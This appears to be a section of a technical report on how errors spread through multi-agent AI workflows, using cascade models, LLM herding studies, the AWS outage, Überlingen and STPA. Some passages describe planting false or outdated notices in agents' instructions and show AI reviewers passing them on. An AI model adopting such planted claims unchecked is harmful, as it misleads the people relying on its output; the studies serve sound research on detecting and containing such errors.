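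Older work gives some support for using propagation measurements to decide where to place safeguards. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri report in *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors* that checks placed this way can need less memory and running time than checks placed by experience and rules of thumb.

### One ratio for the whole chain

Measuring every agent is a lot of work, and a simpler approach compares only the two ends of a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, define an amplification factor:

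amplification factor = hallucination score of the last output ÷ hallucination score of the first output.

A value below 1 means attenuation. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Software split each answer into separate claims, then scored the claims using a comparison with reference facts and an LLM's judgment.

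| | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

Answers from longer chains contained fewer hallucinations but were slightly less accurate. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims to find out why. From one agent to the next, 35% of claims were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 7% became worse, 11% were deleted, and 21% were hallucinations that survived. In about 4% of cases, agents spoiled or removed a correct claim. The amplification factor doesn't show whether a claim was corrected or deleted, but a deleted policy exclusion could cost the insurer as much as an invented one.

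The factor also combines the effect of passing an answer on with the effect of changing models. The published averages imply that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3 was always first in the chain, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA may simply hallucinate less on this measure.

In a smaller comparison, Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order of the models, which helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 as the first agent, but 0.33 to 0.34 as the last of three. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27. So a little more than half of the improvement remains when the same model is at both ends, and the rest seems to come from ending with a different model.

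Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation in which each agent's score equals a fraction of the previous agent's score plus a constant that depends on the question. The constant is important because it represents errors that agents introduce even when their input is clean, which REPA leaves out. If the fraction is 0.6 and the constant is 0.1, the scores approach 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25 as the chain gets longer. They leave estimating the fraction and the constant to future work.

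### What a linear model misses

REPA predicts no error in the final answer if there is none at the start, because its maps only multiply the incoming error. To predict its total error rate, an insurer would also need to add the errors that each agent creates, such as the 3% in the running example.

A linear model also assumes that twice the input error causes twice the output error. Majority voting breaks this assumption. If one of three agents gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it and the error disappears, but if two agents give the same wrong answer, it wins. A linear model that gives each agent equal weight would predict errors of 0.33 and 0.67, when the true values are 0 and 1. Because REPA's coefficients can't be negative, an extra error can never reduce the predicted damage. In practice it might, if a ridiculous date made an agent distrust the whole document.

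These mistakes can add up along a chain. Yu and colleagues prove that the error in the final prediction equals what each map left unexplained, carried through all the maps after it. A poor fit at the extraction agent would therefore also distort the predictions for every agent after it.

GPT-6 Astra accepted planted and natural errors at different rates, and the two may also spread differently. An LLM made the planted errors by changing a small part of a text and keeping the rest fluent, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' failed runs began with bad decisions or fabrications.

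The numbers in the maps are also specific to the models tested. All three of Yu and colleagues' models come from one developer, and the 14-billion-parameter model answered only about a third of the questions correctly in some workflows, even without a planted error. A frontier model of late 2026 would probably reject many errors that that model passed on. The method could still work with a stronger model, but the maps would have to be measured again.

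None of these experiments had a human in the chain, and people would be harder to include. In a paired run, a reviewer would see the same claim twice, once with a planted error and once without, and might remember it the second time. The insurer would have to give the two versions to different reviewers and compare averages over many claims. That could show how reviewers respond in general, but not how a particular reviewer would have responded to the other version.

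## When does one error spread through a whole network?

Most errors in a large organisation reach only a few files, but occasionally one reaches almost everybody. Cascade models are meant to explain the difference. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes others more likely. Engineers and social scientists studied cascades in power grids, markets and fashions long before anyone connected AI agents to one another. Their models describe each agent with only one or two numbers. This is much cruder than Yu and colleagues' response maps, but it makes networks of thousands of agents practical to study.

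### How many failures does each failure cause?

In a branching process, each failure causes a random number of further failures, each of those does the same, and the cascade ends when a generation causes none. *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) applies this model to blackouts. How far a cascade spreads depends mainly on λ, the mean number of further failures each failure causes. If λ is below 1, the cascade dies out, and a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including itself. If λ is above 1, the cascade may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until the whole system has failed.

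Suppose the insurer's staff copy details from old claim files into new ones, and each wrong file leads to λ more wrong files on average. If λ is 0.5, one mistake ends up in an average of two files, including the original. If λ is 0.9, the average is ten, so the damage rises steeply well before λ reaches 1. If λ is 1.5, the mistake still dies out 42% of the time (if the number of copies made from each wrong file follows a Poisson distribution), but in the other 58% it keeps spreading.

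In a power grid, a failing component passes on load instead of a false belief. Dobson and colleagues model many identical components with random initial loads. When one exceeds its limit, it fails and adds a fixed amount of load to each of the others, which may push some of them over their limits. In Lehmann and Bernasconi's *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009), a heavily loaded component can pass on more load, and the others can receive unequal shares.

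The same thing can happen to reviewers, though a workflow graph doesn't show it. If one reviewer falls ill, her colleagues take over her claims, so they have less time for each and miss more errors, even though no wrong statement has passed between them.

Dobson and colleagues recommend keeping λ below a chosen maximum that is less than 1. An engineer can do this without listing every possible sequence of failures, which is impossible in a large grid. But the system must then run below its full capacity, which companies may be reluctant to pay for. Some researchers have also conjectured that power grids drift towards λ = 1 by themselves, although according to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) it isn't clear how.

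A branching process also assumes that failures don't interfere with one another. That is reasonable for the first few failures in a large grid, but in a team of five AI agents, two will soon pass the same error to the same third agent.

### When one contact is enough

People often change their minds only after hearing the same thing from several others. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each agent a threshold, the fraction of its contacts that must adopt something before it does. An agent is "vulnerable" if a single contact is enough. An agent with a threshold of 20% is therefore vulnerable only if it has five or fewer contacts.

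A small seed can set off a very large cascade only if vulnerable agents form a connected group that extends through much of the network. On a large random network, this happens when

Σ k(k − 1)vₖpₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts, vₖ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing both sides by z gives the branching condition again: following a link to another agent must open up more than one new link on average, counting only vulnerable agents.

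Cascades are unlikely in very sparse networks, which have too few links, and in very dense ones, where each agent has so many contacts that a single one can't persuade it. In a network slightly less dense than that, nearly every error dies out, but a rare one reaches almost everybody, and it need not differ from the others. This makes testing difficult, because if 1% of errors spread through the whole company, an insurer that plants 50 test errors has a 60% chance of seeing none of them spread.

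Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether AI agents share a post once a fixed fraction of the accounts they follow have shared it. They asked a small model, mistral:7b, whether it would share a political post, and varied how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction was 20% in both cases, so a rule based only on fractions fails for this model.

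Baumann and Starnini used these single-agent measurements to predict cascades among 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. A version that ignored the number of contacts usually predicted that posts would take off more easily than they did in the simulations, and in one sparse network it missed a cascade that reached most of the agents.

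The researchers acknowledge that the close match is expected, because their agents had no memory and based each decision only on the post and the two counts. Sharing a post is also different from accepting a false fact, especially since the prompt told agents to maximise engagement. The experiment is still a good reason to measure an agent's response with the number of contacts it will actually have.

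### Agreement among agents who copy

An error can also spread through agents who reason correctly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on her private information, because earlier people's actions outweigh it.

Suppose ten agents at the insurer decide in turn whether a suspicious claim is genuine or fraudulent, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent examines a different piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them.

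The first agent follows her evidence. If the second agent's evidence agrees with her verdict, he gives the same one. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both say "genuine". Their verdicts make the claim 75% likely to be genuine, and if the third agent's evidence points to fraud, that figure falls only to 57%. He therefore says "genuine" whatever his evidence shows. The fourth agent learns nothing new from his verdict, so she and everyone after her also say "genuine" whatever their own evidence shows.

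A manager then sees ten agents agree. If ten pieces of evidence had all supported the claim, the probability that it was genuine would be 99.98%. The actual probability is still 75%, because the last eight verdicts added no information. This is lower than the 84% that two agreeing pieces of evidence would justify, because the second verdict might have been a coin toss.

In this example, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one agent working alone. If all ten decided independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 10% of the time.

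These cascades are also easy to break. If a new document that is right 80% of the time points to fraud, the probability that the claim is genuine falls to 43%, and the next agent goes back to using his own evidence. Letting agents see one another's evidence from the start would also help, because enough contrary evidence would then change the verdict. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review by three of the same economists and a colleague, reports that cascades in theoretical models are generally inaccurate and fragile.

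AI agents may copy more than this theory justifies. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of 13 models choose among 48 unfamiliar songs, of which they saw only the titles and lyrics. Some agents decided independently, while others could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the independent ones by about nine times as much, on average, as in a well-known experiment with people. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as among people.

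The human populations usually corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices were closer to people's independent tastes than earlier ones were. The AI populations showed no consistent correction, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

Hashemi and colleagues point out that the comparison with humans isn't controlled, since people listened to real songs and downloaded them. There was no right answer, so following the crowd wasn't necessarily a mistake. More capable models tended to follow the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the lists were sorted. But following the crowd less didn't guarantee that a population would correct itself.

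### A growth condition for teams of AI agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim through a team of AI agents. Each agent i has an adoption probability sᵢ(t), the chance that it relies on the claim in round t. The next round's value is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product Π covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The spread β is the chance that one such agent, having adopted the claim, convinces agent i in a given round. The recovery δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, for example because it checks a source. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

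While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies and gives a condition for early growth:

βρ(A) > δ.

A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue in four ways, so ρ(A) = 4. If a manager exchanges messages with four workers who never contact each other, a route can continue in four ways from the manager but only one way from a worker, back to the manager. The number of routes grows fourfold every two handoffs, or twofold per handoff on average, so ρ(A) = 2.

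To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. The table shows the fitted values and ρ(A), which is calculated from the links in each arrangement. Coverage is the average share of agents that repeated the codeword.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
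| Manager and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | Depends on the links | – | 82% |

The fitted curves follow the measured ones closely, but this only weakly supports the model because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four points to match. A meaningless codeword also gives agents nothing to correct, so the near-zero estimate of δ is unsurprising.

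In a more realistic experiment, Xie and colleagues tested teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. They didn't count explicit rejections of the notice as adoption, which avoids the mistake in Rodrigues's first trip-planning study. In five of the frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent came to rely on the notice, even though the teams included reviewers or quality checkers. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% of agents did.

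The result shows that having a reviewer doesn't guarantee that the work gets checked, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers are incompetent. An agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions, and the LangChain reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, much as the insurance reviewer saw only her summary.

### Testing the condition on a one-way chain

The growth condition is misleading for the one-way chain. Agent 1 writes to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and so on to agent 5, where the chain ends. Because no route continues for ever, ρ(A) is zero, so βρ(A) can't exceed δ however readily agents copy one another. The condition therefore predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% coverage.

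Return links can't explain this result, because the experiment's layered arrangement had none. Xie and colleagues tested return links separately by giving each neighbouring pair a 30% chance of a link in the opposite direction. One such link is enough to raise ρ(A) to at least 1, though the draw had a 24% chance of producing none. The LangChain team also passed work strictly forwards, so its ρ(A) is zero too.

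The condition is mathematically correct, but it describes only what happens eventually if the agents keep working. In a one-way chain, nobody reintroduces the error to the first agent, so once that agent drops it, the later agents will gradually drop it too. With δ = 0.005, an agent keeps the error for an average of 200 rounds, and this experiment lasted five. The insurance chain handles each claim only once, so the payment agent will have sent the money long before the error would die out.

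For a one-way chain, a designer should instead multiply the probabilities that an error passes each handoff, as Hiller and colleagues do with their permeabilities. If each handoff passes on an error 92% of the time, an error from the first of five agents has a 72% chance of reaching the last in a single pass. Yu and colleagues' method also suits this case because it sums over the finite number of routes in the workflow.

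### What can a designer learn from the threshold?

The condition is more useful when work circulates, as in a debate or a team with a shared chat. It then implies that a designer can slow an error by making agents less likely to adopt it, helping them drop it sooner, or removing loops. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

ρ(A) doesn't account for where an error starts. In LangGraph, a false claim reached every agent when it began with the manager, but 9.7% of agents when it began with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The links, and therefore ρ(A), were the same whether the claim began with the manager or a worker.

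The threshold also doesn't show how far an error will get before the work ends. Xie and colleagues built a program that checks messages as they pass between agents. At its strictest setting, the fitted values for a LangGraph team were β = 0.04 and δ = 0, so the condition still predicted growth. But the error would grow by only about 7% per round, taking ten rounds to double. Final coverage was 4%, compared with 80% without the program.

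The program splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that contradict it to the sender with an explanation. Depending on the setting, it checks some or all of the remaining claims against outside evidence, or forwards them with a warning. In tests with deliberately misleading messages on three frameworks, the final result was free of the planted error in an average of 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest. For the worst combination of framework and message, the figure was only 58%. The strictest setting also used almost three times as many tokens per usable result as the fastest.

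The program barely helped unless it blocked false claims. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without the program. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, agents often acknowledged contrary evidence but carried on.

Other researchers have proposed similar thresholds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius to judge whether unsupported claims fade or grow. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) is more explicit about the limits. Its theorem assumes that every agent can eventually influence every other, which isn't true in a one-way chain. The paper also warns that the threshold doesn't determine the size of a cascade or rule out temporary growth. In its simulations of 32 agents, an error reached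 at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when the growth factor was 0.64, and in only 19.6% when it was 1.20, so in networks of this size the risk of a large cascade rises gradually rather than jumping at 1.

Niu and colleagues also examine the trade-off in adding links, which help agents compare answers but give errors more routes. If each agent's own answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With one illustrative set of values, a network of 32 agents can meet this target and stay below the threshold if each agent has 16 to 24 neighbours. If agents adopt errors twice as readily, no network can do both.

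This trade-off assumes that each link stays equally strong as the designer adds more. If every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, extra links leave the threshold unchanged. In a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, links kept their strength. A third of the agents that directly received a false claim adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five contacts, so the average number of first adopters rose from 0.67 with two contacts to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. But in the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the share of other agents that adopted the claim rose only from 20% with two contacts to 33% with four, and stayed at 33% with five.

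### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Real cascades can involve several of these mechanisms at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a long outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how conventional automation, not AI agents, caused it. The outage began in the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans.

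One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started work, but then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest and began deleting old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it had done its check before the new plan was applied. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

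The two Enactors had undone each other's work. The deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. They identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. None of the cascade models covers this first stage, because their networks show which programs affect one another but not that a check can go out of date while a program waits.

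Restoring the records did not end the outage. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines with temporary leases, and many of these had expired while DynamoDB was unavailable. The lease managers tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so, as in a branching process where each event causes another, the backlog could not clear by itself. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting the lease managers, and by 5:28 a.m. they had restored all the leases.

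New servers could start, but the system that connects them to the network had its own backlog. Some servers went into service before their connections worked, so automatic health checks began to alternate between pass and fail, repeatedly removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. This extra work slowed the checking system and triggered more automatic removals, which left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after they had restored the address records.

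AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the original fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail, and to slow incoming work when queues get long. Both limits should reduce the number of further failures each failure causes, whatever the initial fault is.

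## How can failures be represented when no single component is wrong?

In the AWS outage, both Enactors followed their rules, and together they removed the addresses of a working database. Models in which errors spread from agent to agent represent such a failure badly, because they need an initial error to spread. Reliability calculations have the same gap, because they predict that a chain never fails if every step is right.

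The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a less serious example from Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived, even though both the devices and the ferries had worked as designed.

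The insurer could have a similar problem. Suppose it lets the clerk order an emergency advance of $1,000 for people who can't stay in their homes, and the clerk orders one for a family with a flooded kitchen. The coverage agent, working from a summary written before the advance, correctly calculates that the policy covers $5,000 of damage. The reviewer approves that sum, the payment agent pays it, and the family receives $6,000 in total. The advance was justified, the coverage decision follows from the policy, and the reviewer checked everything on her screen, so making each agent more accurate at its own job wouldn't prevent the overpayment.

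### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for failures like these. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Broken components are one possible reason, and unsafe interactions between working components are another. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step method for finding such problems in a design before they cause an accident.

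The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For the insurer, one hazard is that the payments on a claim total more than the policy covers. "The clerk is careless" is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and listing it here could distract the analyst from other causes.

The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller is a person or program that gives commands to achieve a goal. These commands are called control actions and are drawn as downward arrows. The information that comes back is called feedback and is drawn as upward arrows. Each controller also has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about whatever it controls, held as a mental picture in a person or as stored values in a program. An arrow shows only that a command or message can be sent. The analyst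 doesn't assume that it will arrive or that anyone will obey it.

In the third step, the analyst considers how each control action could be unsafe. The table shows this for one handoff in the insurance chain, where the reviewer sends an approval to the payment agent.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't give it | A family with a valid claim can't pay for somewhere to stay |
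| She gives it in the wrong circumstances | She approves the full sum although the clerk has ordered an advance |
| She gives it too early, too late or out of order | She approves before the clerk has entered a correction from the policyholder |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because an approval happens at a single moment |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories cover every kind of unsafe control action, but somebody still has to think of the advance and enter it in the table.

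The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The reviewer approves the full sum because she believes the insurer hasn't paid anything yet. She believes this because the extraction agent wrote the summary before the clerk ordered the advance, and the payment agent never reports its payments to her. One way to supply this missing feedback is to show her all earlier payments before she approves. The analyst also looks for safe commands that could be delivered or carried out incorrectly. For example, if the approval message times out and the software sends it again, the payment agent may pay twice.

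STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard should stop it from doing harm. Analysts therefore can't dismiss a problem by assuming that someone downstream will catch it, but the list can get very long.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the final minutes.

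Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for them. Both also carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
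| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Having heard no reply, the controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
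| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if everybody had followed it. According to simulations that the BFU cites, the first TCAS orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed them. The controller planned for the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's original altitude when they collided, so it would have passed well beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

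The controller didn't know that the Boeing was descending. TCAS had no active link that automatically reported its orders to controllers, and his radar picture, which refreshed every 12 seconds, first showed the descent at 21:35:24. His only other source was the pilots' radio report, which came 23 seconds after the TCAS order. The report was delayed because the Boeing's captain was flying alone at first while his copilot was in the lavatory, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. The controller missed the report, partly because an Airbus called him on another frequency at the same time.

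The Tupolev crew received contradictory orders from TCAS and the air traffic controller. When a copilot pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left.

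Überlingen is only a partial example of a failure without mistakes, because the BFU lists the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the TCAS order among the causes. The controller would have had to act a minute earlier to keep the required separation. But he was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and the backup telephone was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to call him. An STPA control structure can represent these causes too, because it can include the managers who set the staffing and the technicians who disabled the equipment.

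### What a two-party model would have missed

A two-party model of the Tupolev crew and its TCAS would show a valid order and a crew that disobeyed it. This finding is useful because it supports the BFU's recommendation that pilots should follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them. But the model would omit the controller's competing order and his reason for repeating it.

The same model, applied to the Boeing crew, would show no problem. TCAS gave a valid order, and the BFU concluded that the crew reacted correctly. An analyst has to consider both aircraft together to see the danger.

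| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev stays level | Collision course | Safe separation |
| Tupolev descends | Safe separation | Collision course |

Analysts also have to keep the information available to each party separate. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) began by constructing a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller.

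TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew did the opposite of what it advised. The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions, and these conditions weren't met as the two descended together. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that, according to the simulations, would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing crew had followed the new order.

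### Several controllers working together

Basic STPA can describe the Überlingen problem as "the controller orders a descent while the other aircraft is descending", but only if the analyst thinks of that combination. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provides a framework for finding such causes systematically. It covers how team members establish roles, transfer authority, coordinate and help one another with control tasks.

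An extension called STPA-Teaming then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions by considering gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the insurance example, there is an overlap because the clerk and the reviewer can both order a payment, and a gap because neither is responsible for deducting the advance. If each controller either gives one command or doesn't, two controllers have four possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so the method groups combinations and automates part of the search. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues' *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2026) describes a related method.

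### Variation, information and constraints

Control structures suit organisations with clear lines of authority. Other methods start from the work itself.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to show how ordinary variations in work can combine into an unusual result. An analyst draws each activity as a hexagon whose corners represent its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Lines connect one activity's output to an aspect of another activity. The analyst then asks how each activity normally varies and what happens if several variations coincide.

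Suppose the clerk usually finishes entering claims by five o'clock, but a storm brings more calls and she finishes at half past. The extraction agent always starts at five, so it summarises some incomplete records. The reviewer could normally query these, but the storm has given her twice as many claims. A late clerk or a busy reviewer alone would be harmless. Unlike the rules for transforming failures described earlier, FRAM doesn't require the analyst to classify any of these variations as an error.

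Distributed cognition treats a group of people and their tools as a single system that remembers and calculates. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the approach partly by studying navigation on ships. An analyst traces how a piece of information moves between people, documents and displays, how its form changes, and who can use it at each moment. At Überlingen, the Boeing's pilots and its TCAS unit had the information that the aircraft was descending, but the control room did not have it for most of the last 36 seconds.

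Cognitive work analysis examines what people and machines could do, including in situations nobody planned for. The analyst draws a system's purposes, the functions that serve them and the resources available for each function, then examines the constraints on what people can do. A diagram of a standard procedure, by contrast, shows one sequence of tasks. The insurer's purpose is to pay what it owes promptly, and one function is to establish the extent of the damage. The clerk's record serves that function, but so would photographs, a plumber's invoice or a telephone call. If the extraction agent broke down, the reviewer could use the diagram to find another way to establish the damage.

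*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* objects to designing for one person and one machine, and proposes cognitive work analysis as a way to bring ideas such as distributed cognition into design. Naikar and colleagues want human-AI systems to be self-organising, meaning that they adapt how they divide the work as circumstances change. This would help when something happens that the plan didn't cover, but it makes the analyst's job harder because the control structure can change. If a second reviewer takes over half the claims on a busy day, for example, each reviewer may assume that the other is checking the advances.

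### Detecting a disturbance from communication

Layered dynamics is a way to measure how a whole system responds to a disturbance while it is running. The researcher records several kinds of data, or layers, and looks for sudden changes in their entropy. Entropy measures how varied a pattern is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the time that the system spends in pattern i. For communication, a simple version uses the share of messages on each channel. If staff at the insurer use four channels equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If a confusing new form leads them to send 85% of their messages to the clerk and 5% on each of the other channels, it falls to 0.85 bits. A manager could notice this before anybody had found the cause.

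Cooke describes an application to a simulated space mission. People played most of the parts, which included mission control, astronauts on a space station, and a moon colony with an untrustworthy robot. The researchers introduced disturbances such as an asteroid strike on the moon and an astronaut's tether coming loose. They recorded who talked to whom, vehicle positions, and two participants' heart rate variability. They could see which parts of the system a disturbance affected and how its effects spread by comparing when entropy changed in each layer.

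A researcher can't tell from a change in entropy alone whether the system is recovering or deteriorating, and still has to look at what people did. Entropy would fall just as far if the insurer's staff had sensibly agreed to send their questions to one expert.

Cooke describes another experiment in which this would matter. Teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone, and one member was an experimenter pretending to be an AI system. When a display of location information failed, the human members worked around the problem by passing information to each other. When the supposed AI failed, they could get their photograph only by repeating the request until it complied, and many gave up. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did. Both failures changed how the team communicated, but only the display failure led to an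 effective workaround.

### Petri nets for mixed workflows

Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in 1962, describe work in a form that software can check. A circle, or place, represents a condition, such as "decision ready for review". A rectangle, or transition, represents an event, such as an approval. Tokens in the places show the current state. A transition can happen only when all its input places hold the tokens it needs, and then moves tokens to its output places. Because several transitions can be ready at once, a Petri net can represent people and AI agents working in parallel.

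In a coloured Petri net, tokens also carry data that transitions can depend on. *Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* (2025) proposes coloured nets for systems in which people and AI closely share decisions and, for looser groups of agents, nets that can change their own structure. Tokens can represent messages, tasks or abilities, so one diagram can cover people and software.

In the insurance example, the emergency advance and the full payment would be separate transitions. A program that lists every state the net can reach would find one in which both have happened and the family has $6,000. The insurer could prevent this by having each claim's token record the amount already paid. The advance would raise that amount from $0 to $1,000, and the final payment would be $5,000 minus the amount already paid. The net would also block an advance after the final payment. The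 program could then confirm that this claim never receives more than $5,000, whatever the order of events.

This is stronger evidence than an analyst's opinion, but it applies only to the net as drawn. A net of the Überlingen procedures in which crews always obey TCAS would contain no collision. The number of reachable states can also grow very quickly as a designer adds agents and data.

### Do the results depend on the analyst?

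With most of these methods, two analysts may draw different diagrams and find different problems. Researchers tested STPA and two other systems-based methods by checking whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. The test did not include FRAM, which leaves at least as much to the analyst's judgement.

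Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped to develop STPA, so independent comparisons deserve more weight. In one, researchers studying an autonomous system for handling shipping containers judged both STPA and an older method, HAZOP, well suited to the job. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better, because an insurer has limited time to investigate each item. The low reliability is a good reason to have several people analyse a system separately and compare their results, but a missing feedback link is real even if only one of them finds it.

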